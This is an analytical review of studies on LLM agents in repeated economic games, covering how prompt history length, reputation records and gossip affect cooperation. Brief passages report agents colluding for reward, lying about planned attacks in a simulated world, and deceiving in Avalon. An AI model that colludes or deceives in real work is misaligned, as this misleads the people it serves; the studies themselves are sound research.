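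Putting the decoded belief into the prompt as text had a much stronger effect. It changed the models' choices considerably and reduced Llama's preference for the letter A, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. A model given the right probability still has to do the comparison above, and in half of the random games the probability is irrelevant. GPT-4 did better with this kind of help in 2023, but its partner's moves were certain.

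The mismatch also appears without probes. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three open models with 12 to 14 billion weights play five card and board games, and asked separately for a move and for a belief about what the opponent was hiding. The move was a best reply to the stated belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with about 37% for a random move. Where the move varied with the situation, Qwen2.5 beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral-Nemo by 17, while OLMo-2 was 4 points below it. Adding a transcript of recent hands hardly changed how well moves matched beliefs. Kingston and colleagues warn that the two questions described the opponent differently, so wording may explain some of the mismatch.

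### When the model can reason first

The main reason not to apply these results to current agents is that the models had to answer with a single letter. In the appendix, Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning before answering. Outsiders can't read these models' hidden states, so the researchers tested only their stated beliefs and choices. Both models stated far more accurate beliefs in nearly every test, and the preference for certain letters mostly disappeared. They also did *better* when the opponent played differently in red and blue rounds, presumably because they could work through the extra evidence step by step. Their updates still lost coherence over the rounds, but more slowly.

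For GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, the best reply to its own stated belief would have earned more than its actual play in 8.5% of games with two options and 28.1% of games with three. The model also had a letter bias, but towards B.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* follows a model's reasoning sentence by sentence to see what it changes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model, played 250 Prisoner's Dilemma games of 30 rounds each. The payoffs are the same as in the first section, the record shows the last ten rounds, and the prompt gives a 70% chance of another round. After each sentence, the researchers cut off the reasoning and asked two multiple-choice questions about which of five strategies the opponent was using and whether the model would cooperate or defect. The table compares the model's answers before any reasoning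 with its answers after all the reasoning. The last two columns give the average probability of the best move.

| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Permanent retaliation | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

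The gap between belief and action was clearest against the constant defector. Before reasoning, the model already identified this opponent 91% of the time but gave only a 34% probability to defecting. Reasoning raised the probability of defecting to 94%, while the model's belief about the opponent hardly changed.

The improvements in the other rows are less impressive than they look. Defecting is the best move against the first three opponents and cooperating is best against tit-for-tat, so the probability of defecting rose against all four, from around 30% to between 65% and 94%. A model that simply became more inclined to defect the longer it reasoned would show the same three improvements and the same failure against tit-for-tat. Still, the model's belief about its opponent seemed to matter against tit-for-tat, because the model tended to cooperate in rounds where it had identified the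 opponent correctly.

The timing also suggests that the model's belief about its opponent guides its move. The answer about the opponent settled about 29% of the way through the reasoning for constant defectors and 88% of the way through for tit-for-tat, while the choice of move typically settled at 98%. Changes in the belief predicted later changes in the move better than the reverse. But reasoning can undo a correct belief. Of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong answer, 94.6% had contained the right one earlier, though this can easily happen when the answer can change after every sentence. In one round, the model was almost certain that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat until it revisited one of its own earlier defections, and the probability of tit-for-tat fell to nearly zero within about eight sentences.

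A model can reason its way to one move in writing and then play another. When Schmied and colleagues had a Gemma 2 model calculate which button to press, 89% of its written calculations pointed to the right one, but it often pressed another.

Against tit-for-tat, the DeepSeek model got worse at identifying its opponent as the game went on. The average probability it assigned to the right opponent fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, and the model's probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. *Tracking Representations* describes this as premature commitment to a wrong belief, but the prompt contains none of the model's earlier reasoning, so the cause must be the record. When the model defects, tit-for-tat defects back, and the record starts to look like a game against a constant defector.

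The mistake can more than halve a player's expected score. After a mutual defection, a player who keeps defecting against tit-for-tat can expect 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3 points, from the rest of the game. A player who returns to cooperation gets 0 in the next round and 3 in each later one, for an expected total of 7. But once both players have defected ten times in a row, the ten rounds in the prompt give the player no way to tell the two opponents apart.

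## How many past rounds are shown

*The Memory Curse*, published in May 2026, reports that agents shown longer records cooperated less, and usually earned less, in most of the games and models it covers. One would expect longer records to help, because a record of more than ten rounds might still show that an opponent cooperated before both players got stuck in defection.

### Seven models, four games, up to 80 rounds

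The researchers used seven open models released between 2023 and 2025. Two or three copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that there was a 99% chance of another round, and asked them to maximize their long-run total and write out their reasoning before each move. The record covered the latest 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran each combination three times.

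The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a version of the Trust Game. In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pot. The pot grows by half and is split equally among all three. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both get the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 points more and the higher claimant 2 points less. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In this version of the Trust Game, both players choose at the same time. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10 points, mutual defection gives each 4, and defecting against a cooperator can earn 20.

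The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices at some of the history lengths:

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
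| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Cooperation was usually low with no record, which makes sense because players can't punish defections they can't see. It tended to peak when the record showed one to five rounds, then fall as more were shown. GPT-OSS-20B lost most of its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a record of only five rounds, so the record doesn't have to be very long to reduce cooperation.

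The researchers count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", meaning that cooperation fell as the record grew. They call the other 10 "immune", meaning that cooperation stayed at 95% or higher. Five of the seven models were immune in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only Qwen was in the Trust Game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma at every record length from 1 to 80 rounds, but hardly at all in the Trust Game when the record was 80 rounds long.

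The division between cursed and immune models is rather loose. Mistral counts as cursed in the Trust Game for a fall of 3 percentage points between lengths 2 and 80, while Qwen counts as immune there although it dipped to 90.2% at length 10. Qwen's collapse in the Traveler's Dilemma is also milder than it looks, because its average payoff fell only from 4.85 points per round at length 2 to 3.97 at length 80, about what two players earn if both claim 4. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse in that game, ending with 2.17 points, close to the 2 points of the Nash equilibrium.

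### How one defection could fill the record

In the proposed mechanism, one player defects once, by accident or as an experiment. The partner sees this and defects in return, the first player retaliates, and the record shows each defection. If the record covers two rounds, two rounds of mutual cooperation are enough to clear it. If it covers 80 rounds, the first defection stays in view for 80 rounds and each retaliation adds another, until the record contains little except defection.

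A longer record is more likely to contain a defection, even before anyone retaliates. Suppose that one round in a hundred contains a stray defection. A two-round record would then be free of defections 98% of the time, and an 80-round record only 0.99⁸⁰ = 45% of the time. With the 80-round record, an agent that defects whenever it sees a defection would defect in most rounds. This would be a conditional strategy like those described earlier, but based on the whole visible record instead of the last round.

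A learner might also defect given such a record. In round 256 of one Trust Game run, Gemma could see 80 past rounds and reasoned that its partner always defected, so it should keep defecting and collect 4 points. Defecting is the best reply to a partner who will never change. When the same model could see only two past rounds, it had switched to cooperation to find out what would happen.

The agents gave up on cooperation too easily, though. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 100 points for mutual defection, 200 for mutual cooperation, and nothing for cooperating against a defector. An agent that tries cooperating once against a defector therefore loses 100 points compared with defecting. If the partner responds by cooperating from then on, the agent gains 100 points in each later round, and with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, 99 more rounds are expected. Trying is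 therefore worthwhile even if the chance of success is only about 1%. The partner was a copy of the same model given the same history, so an agent that considered this had good reason to try.

Other reasoning looks more like continuing a pattern. In round 500 of a public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's entire reasoning was a copy of the last line of the record, in which all three players had defected, followed by another defection.

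### What the agents wrote

To find out what changes as the record grows, the researchers counted words in about 378,000 pieces of reasoning. They first compared words about the future, such as "long-term" and "reputation", with words about risk and past patterns, such as "exploit" and "consistently". At a record length of 80, words about the future made up an average of 50% of the matched words in immune settings and 34% in cursed ones.

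A second count covered suspicious and cooperative words. The abstract associates the breakdown with a loss of forward-looking intent "rather than rising paranoia", and suspicious words in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning fell slightly, from 14.4 per thousand at history length 2 to 12.9 at length 80. One figure still shows a "paranoia ratio" that rises with history length, because the ratio divides suspicious words by suspicious and cooperative words together. Cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand, which pushed the ratio up from 0.29 to 0.49.

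Neither count can establish causation, because agents who have defected for 80 rounds have little cooperation to write about. The word lists are also crude. "Mutual" counts as cooperative even in "mutual defection", and "consistently" counts against an agent even when the agent notes that everyone has consistently cooperated.

Training a model to reason differently is a better test. The researchers trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 reasoning texts from the public goods game. They chose texts that another model had rated as strongly forward-looking, regardless of the move that followed. At a history length of 80, the retrained model cooperated at least 95.9% of the time in all four games, while the original cooperated between 16.6% and 85.3% of the time.

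However, 98% of forward-looking texts ended in cooperation, so Mistral may only have learned to cooperate. Its success in the three games it hadn't trained on doesn't rule this out. In the published rules, cooperation is labeled A0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, as in the training game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, A0 is the lowest claim, so the model can't have been repeating a label there, but it could still have learned a general tendency to cooperate. Playing it against an opponent that always defects would help separate the two explanations, because a model that thinks ahead should stop cooperating.

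### Replacing the past with cooperation

In the most informative test, the researchers kept the Trust Game record at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest few with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares the most extreme version, with 78 invented rounds and two real ones, with ordinary records of 80 rounds and of two rounds. The figures are again percentages of cooperative choices.

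| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |

The first and last columns have records of the same length, so length alone can't explain the loss of cooperation. Replacing real rounds with invented ones both removes evidence of defection and adds false evidence of cooperation. The middle column helps separate these two effects, because a short record removes old defections without adding anything. Gemma's cooperation was 42 points higher with two real rounds than with 80, and the invented rounds added another 33. For the two Llama models, the short record accounts for about half of the total difference.

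Recent rounds outweighed older ones. When shown 40 invented rounds followed by 40 real ones, Gemma cooperated 10.6% of the time, about as often as with the 40 real rounds alone (11.8%). A good learner might well do the same, because a partner who cooperated long ago but has defected ever since will probably defect again.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, the researchers also invented records that mixed rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds where both players made the lowest claim. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time after a mixed record and 41.8% after a purely cooperative one. The Llama models almost always cooperated in both cases.

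With only three runs per setting, some of these results are noisy. Replacing just the two oldest of the 80 rounds apparently raised Gemma's cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma from 35.3% to 82.3%. Replacing the five oldest gave 62.2%, with a standard deviation of 53 points, so the runs must have ended at nearly opposite extremes. The paper also gives two figures for GPT-OSS-20B in the public goods game at length 80, 5.2% and 21.2%, apparently from separate sets of runs. The steady declines over many history lengths are much more convincing than any single figure.

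### Unequal records

If both players have long records, either one could be causing the breakdown, so the researchers paired a player who saw two past rounds with one who saw 80. In the Trust Game, the player with the longer record cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout, the player who saw two rounds cooperated 32.3% of the time and the player who saw 80 cooperated 4.2% of the time.

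This is good evidence that the record affects the player who reads it, because both players went through the same game. But player 2 always had the longer record, and according to the paper, payoffs depend on a player's role. Swapping the roles would show how much of the gap comes from the record.

The public goods game doesn't have this problem, since all three players have the same payoffs. In groups with one short record and two long ones, the GPT-OSS-20B agent with the short record cooperated 37.7% of the time, while the agents with long records cooperated 5.0% of the time. The gap was 22 points for Mistral, 5 for Gemma and less than 1 for Llama-4-Scout. Llama-3.3 nearly always cooperated regardless of the record.

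### Answers without reasoning

In the last test, the agents gave only their move. At length 80, Llama-3.3 cooperated in every round of the Trust Game, compared with 6.9% of rounds when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies the curse.

Their largest differences come from picking, for each model, the game in which reasoning did the most damage. Elsewhere reasoning sometimes helped. Gemma cooperated 53.0% of the time in the public goods game with reasoning and never without it. Models that answered directly often made the same choice at nearly every history length, and an agent that ignores the record can't suffer from a long one. (At length 3, several of these models suddenly behaved much as they did with reasoning. Gemma's cooperation in the public goods game jumped from 0% to 79.2% and went back to 0% at length 5, so the setup may have differed there.)

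The collapse also occurs when the models are told to output only their move. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 96.8% at length 2 to 25.3% at length 80, and GPT-OSS-120B's in the Trust Game fell from 90.6% to 1.6%. However, OpenAI trained both models to reason before they answer, so they may have done so despite the instruction.

### Erasing an opponent's defections

If visible defections cause the trouble, deleting them should help. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tests this and reports that deletion "deepens the collapse of cooperation", but its numbers don't support that conclusion.

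The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 20-round games against an opponent that always defected. After 14 rounds, the program deleted the opponent's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged. Some agents never had a record, and some also wrote reflections that stayed in their later prompts.

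Cooperation fell by 5.1 percentage points after the program deleted the defections and by 5.4 points when it changed nothing. Among agents that had a record, the decline was 4.2 points with the deletion and 10.0 points without it.

Most of that decline comes from the way Monoli and colleagues calculated it. Agents with a record nearly all cooperated in the first round, before they knew anything about the opponent, but rarely did in the second. The first round raises the average for the first 14 rounds by about 6 percentage points. If that round is left out, cooperation rises slightly after the deletion.

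Replacing defections with cooperation may work better than deleting them, but this would explain only part of the difference between the two studies. In the Trust Game, invented cooperation added a good deal to the effect of a short record, but the short record also helped on its own.

The opponent probably matters more. In *The Memory Curse*, the partner was another copy of the model with an equally cooperative record, so an agent that tried cooperation could expect cooperation in return. In the other study, the opponent kept defecting regardless of the record, so the agent's best reply was to keep defecting too. Adding invented cooperative rounds to the record in games against a constant defector would test this. An agent that learns should be misled into cooperating for a few rounds and then stop.

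Agents that wrote reflections also kept some of the evidence that the program deleted. An agent might write that its opponent had defected consistently, and that reflection stayed in the prompt after the program deleted the record of the defections. After the deletion, cooperation fell by 9.3 points among agents with reflections and by 0.8 points among those without. The gap was smaller when the program left the record alone (7.8 and 2.9 points), which fits the idea that reflections preserved deleted evidence. However, there seem to have been only three runs for each model and condition.

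With neither a record nor reflections, agents cooperated exactly 50.00% of the time both before and after round 14. The rate is so exact that two of the four models probably always cooperated and the other two never did. Monoli and colleagues instead interpret it as a natural tendency of language models to cooperate.

A scripted defector also prevents a cycle of retaliation, because it defects whatever the agent does. Fontana and colleagues tested three models against a constant defector in 2024. The number of rounds shown affected only Llama 2, which drifted back to cooperation when it saw the full record.

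Removing old rounds can also end unwelcome cooperation, such as collusion. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents that had begun to collude for a reward did not keep colluding once their records no longer covered the rewarded period.

### A hundred agents that can move away

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, let agents move away from a bad partner, which agents in the studies above couldn't do. They placed 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone nearby. In each of 500 steps, an agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move. Its prompt included what each neighbour was currently doing and up to three earlier encounters with that neighbour.

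| Earlier encounters shown | Cooperation, with personalities | Cooperation, without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

In the first column of results, each agent had random scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness. When these agents saw no record of past encounters, they gathered into a large cooperative cluster. When they saw one encounter, clusters repeatedly formed and broke up, and when they saw three, the agents scattered and defected. In this version of the game, each player loses a point when both defect, so moving away from everyone is a sensible response.

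Cooperation fell much less when the agents had no assigned personalities. This fits the idea that someone has to defect before cooperation starts to fall. Random traits produce some disagreeable agents who defect early, and the record then keeps showing those defections to their neighbours. The results with personalities come from ten runs per length, and those without come from three.

In this study, a record of just one earlier encounter sharply reduced cooperation, whereas in *The Memory Curse* a record of one or two rounds usually raised it. But this study's agents with no record could still see whether each neighbour was cooperating, which is roughly what a one-round record provides. Measured from that starting point, the results of both studies suggest that showing more history reduces cooperation.

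Hishiki and colleagues also rated the tone of the agents' remarks about the past on a scale from −1 to +1. The average fell from +0.60 with no record to −0.24 with a record of three encounters. This may be because agents surrounded by defectors have worse things to write about. The average also fell, from +0.49 to −0.09, when only the first 30 steps were counted, but neighbours could already have started defecting by then.

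The first version of the study reported the opposite effect for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that cooperated more when it saw more past rounds. Hishiki and colleagues had suggested that differences in training could be one reason for the contrast. The revised version omits the Gemma results pending further validation, so they can't yet count as evidence that the effect reverses between models. *Coopshift* (2026) also points to training, reporting that the memory curse gets worse with post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

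## Records of how a partner treated others

In most of the experiments so far, the record covered the agent's own past games. Such a record is of little use to an agent that meets a new partner every round, because the last partner's moves don't predict the next one's. The agent needs a reputation record, which shows how its partner has treated other players. Game theorists call helping those who have helped others indirect reciprocity, and it can sustain cooperation even among players who never meet again.

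### Why one level of information is not enough

The usual test is the Donor Game. In each round, one player of every pair, the donor, can give up c points so that the other, the recipient, gains b points, where b is larger than c. The players then swap roles and find new partners. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove that if the game never ends and everyone sees all past moves, cooperation can be an equilibrium when

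γ ≥ c/b,

where γ is the discount on payoffs one round later. A donor who helps pays c now and gains b in the next round if the next donor helps in turn, which is worth γb today.

The recipient's record doesn't affect what the donor earns in the current round, because helping costs c and refusing costs nothing, whoever the recipient is. A selfish donor has a reason to read the record only because later donors will see whether it helped, so it has to estimate how they will judge a refusal.

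Suppose c is 1, b is 3, and Dev has refused everyone he has met. Mara sees his record and refuses him. In the next round Mara is a recipient, and her donor, Nils, reads "Mara refused to help". Dev's record contains the same line. If Nils helps only those who helped last time, he refuses Mara, and she misses out on 3 points after saving 1. She would have scored higher by helping Dev. But if every donor reasons this way, everyone helps Dev, and he has no reason to change.

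A second level of information solves Mara's problem. If the record reads "Mara refused to help Dev, who had refused to help Olga", Nils can see that she had a reason. But a third level could show that Olga was a notorious defector herself, in which case Dev was right to refuse her and Mara was wrong to refuse Dev.

Rules for assigning reputations differ in how they treat refusals like Mara's. Image scoring counts helping as good and refusing as bad, so, as *Tit for Tattling* (2022) points out, it punishes people for doing what it prescribes. The other two rules in the table also consider the recipient's reputation:

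| Donor's action | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Simple standing and stern judging belong to the "leading eight", a set of rules that can keep cooperation stable. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) places simple standing at the lenient end of the set and stern judging at the strict end. The number eight comes from a count in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023). A rule must cover eight cases, because the donor can be good or bad, the recipient can be good or bad, and the donor can help or refuse. Stable cooperation requires a particular verdict in five of these cases. For instance, a good donor who refuses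 a bad recipient must stay good, and a bad donor who helps a good recipient must become good again. The verdict in each of the other three cases can be either good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules.

None of these rules requires a long history if somebody keeps the labels up to date, because each new label depends only on the latest action and the current labels. An agent that gets a list of past actions instead of labels must work out the labels itself, and may need the list to go back to the first round.

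### New partners compared with the same partner

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave agents such a list, cut off after three rounds. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. The games were similar to those in *The Memory Curse*: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game. They prompted each agent to maximize its own points and told it there was an 80% chance of another round.

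Agents either played a single round, played repeatedly with the same partners, or got new partners in every round along with a reputation record. The basic record listed the partner's recent games. The nested record also listed, under each game, what the partner's opponent had done before that game, what that opponent's own opponents had done, and so on.

In the paper's example of a nested record, the agent is about to play Agent 10, who defected against a cooperating Agent 9 in round 8. Whether Agent 10 had a good reason depends on what Agent 9 did earlier, but the record starts at round 8. The same defection appears four times, because it belongs to both players' histories and each history appears under two headings. An agent that reacts to the number of defections it sees, as some agents in *The Memory Curse* may have done, could mistake one defection for several.

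The next table puts average payoffs on a scale from 0, if everyone defects, to 100, if everyone cooperates:

| Game | Single round | Same partners | New partners, basic record | New partners, nested record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 77 | 41 | 36 |
| Public goods | 3 | 33 | 17 | 10 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 6 | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| Trust Game | 9 | 89 | 67 | 43 |
| Average | 7 | 59 | 32 | 23 |

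The basic reputation record raised cooperation about half as much as keeping the same partners did, and it had no effect in the Traveler's Dilemma. In theory, reputation can sustain full cooperation in all four games with these settings, so incentives alone don't explain the shortfall.

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that information about partners' partners does more harm than good, or at least that their way of writing it does. Most of the evidence for this comes from the Trust Game. They also ran the Prisoner's Dilemma with other record lengths and continuation probabilities. Across all five settings, the nested record did better than the basic one in two and worse in three, once by less than a point. Some results also differ greatly between neighbouring settings. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 89, 9 and 80 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with nested records of two, three and four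 rounds. The repeated runs within each setting agreed fairly well, so chance doesn't easily explain these differences, but the length of the record doesn't seem to either.

Oddly, agents with reputation records cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue. The averaging method may partly explain this. The researchers always ran 15 rounds and weighted each by the chance that the game would have reached it. The first round gets 30% of the weight when the continuation probability is 70%, but about 13% when it is 90%. Agents cooperated more with partners who had no history yet, as in the first round, so a lower continuation probability could raise the average even if agents played the same way in every round.

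Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. The agent's own bad experiences could account for this drop, because partners without a history exist only in the first round, before the agent has met any defectors. According to another model's classification of the agents' reasoning, they worried about the other players' intentions in 58% of decisions with reputation records and almost never mentioned returning good or bad treatment.

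### Strategies passed to the next generation

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) studies whether groups get better at indirect reciprocity over time. The models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Each group had twelve copies of one model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o), which played the Donor Game for 12 rounds. No two agents met twice. Each agent started with 10 units, and a recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor and to whom, how much that earlier recipient had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

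Every agent wrote a strategy before the first round. After the twelfth round, the program kept the six richest agents and replaced the others with new ones, whose prompts included the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

Donations tended to rise over the generations with Claude and fall with GPT-4o, while Gemini showed no clear trend. In each model's best run, the average share that agents donated changed by +4.35% per generation for Claude, +1.23% for Gemini and −1.65% for GPT-4o. Average wealth was in the thousands of units in the best Claude run and only in the tens for GPT-4o, but wealth exaggerates the difference in generosity because gifts compound. A group that gives nothing ends with 10 units each, while a group that always gives everything ends with an average of 30,720.

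The rise in donations doesn't show that any agent learned from past rounds, because the program removed the poorer half of the agents and the new ones read strategies that had already worked. A better sign that donors used the record would be generous agents ending up richer than stingy ones, since an agent gains from giving only if later donors reward it. This happened in six of the ten generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's, but six out of ten is about what chance would produce.

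Vallinder and Hughes report that Claude's strategies became more elaborate over the generations and began to consider how a recipient's own partners had behaved, which is the information Nils needed to judge Mara. Claude's groups did even better when agents could spend resources to punish one another, while the other two models' groups didn't. But Claude's results varied widely between runs.

### Gossip

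In these experiments the program wrote the reputation record, so it was accurate. Zhu and colleagues instead had the agents write it, using eight models from 2024 and 2025 in a Donor Game. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, and later donors could read all the messages.

Without the messages, six of the eight models never cooperated. GPT-4o mini cooperated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With the messages, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek V3.1 in its reasoning mode. The games were short. Judging by the reported scores, each agent was a donor only four times.

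The reasoning models' choices seemed to reflect why reputation matters. These models mostly did not help when the game had a known end, even with gossip, and they cooperated more when the prompt made future payoffs more valuable. Some models without reasoning kept cooperating until the end, even when it was known in advance. These behaviors are responses to the rules of the game, like GPT-5's response to the continuation probability in the study by Pal and colleagues.

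The agents also responded to the record. When the researchers added a player that always defected and never posted, the agents helped it less and less as complaints accumulated. A fixed rule of refusing anyone with bad reviews would produce the same decline. In a harder test, two defectors praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two defectors.

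Cooperation dropped sharply when the messages were replaced with a 1 or a 0, unless the prompt explained which digit was good. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with text, possibly because a sentence can explain why a donor refused and a single digit, like an image score, can't.

### Labels that stick to a name

Written reputations may also persist because agents repeat what they wrote before. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five copies of GPT-5.1, named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve, play 50 consecutive games of Avalon, in which three good players try to complete missions and two evil players secretly try to sabotage them. The players vote on who goes on each mission, so the outcome depends heavily on whom they trust.

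The program drew new roles for each game and revealed them at the end. Each agent then wrote a short assessment of its own play and an observation about every other player. In later games, its prompt contained its last three self-assessments and its accumulated observations of the others. The agents used this material in their discussions, where Ellawela counted 105 references to earlier games.

Agents used some labels more often for some players than for others, calling Charlie "subtle" 38 times, Diana 35 times and Alice only 9 times. Ellawela treats this as a stable reputation for Charlie, but Diana's count is almost as high. Four agents also wrote about Charlie after each of 50 games, which should give about 200 observations, so most of them did not use the word.

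The labels also depended on the player's role. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after he had played a good role and never after an evil one. They used the word for Alice 28 times after a good role and once after an evil one. The agents already knew the roles when they wrote, and they would hardly call a player straightforward after learning that the player had spent the game deceiving them. The difference therefore may not mean that they noticed how each player behaves when lying.

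The players with the best reputations later got more places on missions than those with the worst. After 20 games, Alice and Diana had received the most positive words, and Bob and Eve the fewest. Over the remaining 30 games, Alice and Diana got 150 places and Bob and Eve got 103.

The roles are drawn afresh each game, so having been good in earlier games is no evidence of being good now. If Alice's reputation came partly from drawing good roles early on, trusting her for it was a mistake. Bob warned of this in game 35, saying that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had turned evil. A player's style could still be informative, but all five players were the same model, so only their names, seats and notes could make them play differently. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how often each player was good in the last 30 games, which would affect who got picked.

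Swapping names would help show whether a label such as "subtle" reflects how an agent plays. After game 25, the agents playing as Charlie and Alice would trade names and seats but keep their own notes. The other agents' notes about "Charlie" and "Alice" would stay unchanged. If "subtle" describes how the original Charlie agent plays, the others should start applying it to Alice within a few games. If they are repeating their earlier notes, they should keep applying it to Charlie. The label could also stay with Charlie because of something about the name or the seat, so the experimenter should repeat the swap with the old notes deleted. A scripted player with a distinctive style would make the test more sensitive, because five copies of one model may not play differently enough for the others to notice.

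In Ellawela's other games, which had five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without. Memory may therefore help the good side, though it made no difference in the five-player games. The 50 games with Alice and the others are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the notes link them all into a single run.

### A record of kept and broken promises

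A reputation record can also cover what players said. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) placed 20 GPT-5 mini agents in a network where each had about five neighbours. For up to 40 turns, the agents built industry and armies, attacked neighbours to take their industry, and used up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The prompt included the false statement that green industry could restore it. Each agent could announce whom it would attack next turn, if anyone. In some runs, agents saw a summary of how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

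The researchers varied this truthfulness record and whether the prompt said that lying was allowed:

| Lying explicitly allowed | Truthfulness record | Biosphere left | Agents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 26% |
| No | Yes | 54% | 32% |
| Yes | No | 46% | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 61% | 47% |

Runs with the truthfulness record had a better-preserved biosphere and more survivors in both comparisons. The share of runs in which the biosphere collapsed fell from 13% to 0%, but this may be a difference of only four runs, since the percentages fit a fall from 4 runs in 30 to none.

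But the record left the overall rate of lying largely unchanged. About 44% of announcements were false when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% when it allowed lying. The record did reduce "backstabbing", which means promising peace and then attacking, but this was already rare, at about 0.4% to 2% of announcements. The number of attacks barely changed, so it isn't clear how the record protected the biosphere. Agents may have taken threats from unreliable neighbours less seriously and built fewer weapons in response, but the researchers don't test this.

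The lie rates should also be read with caution. In most false announcements, the agent either didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named. An agent that announces an attack and then finds that its target has built a larger army has a good reason to call it off, but the study counts that as a lie. A summary that only measures how often words and actions matched would have the same weakness as the one-line record of Mara's refusal, because a neighbour who called off an attack would look as untrustworthy as one who broke a promise of peace.

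## Anonymous data on peers when matching them pays

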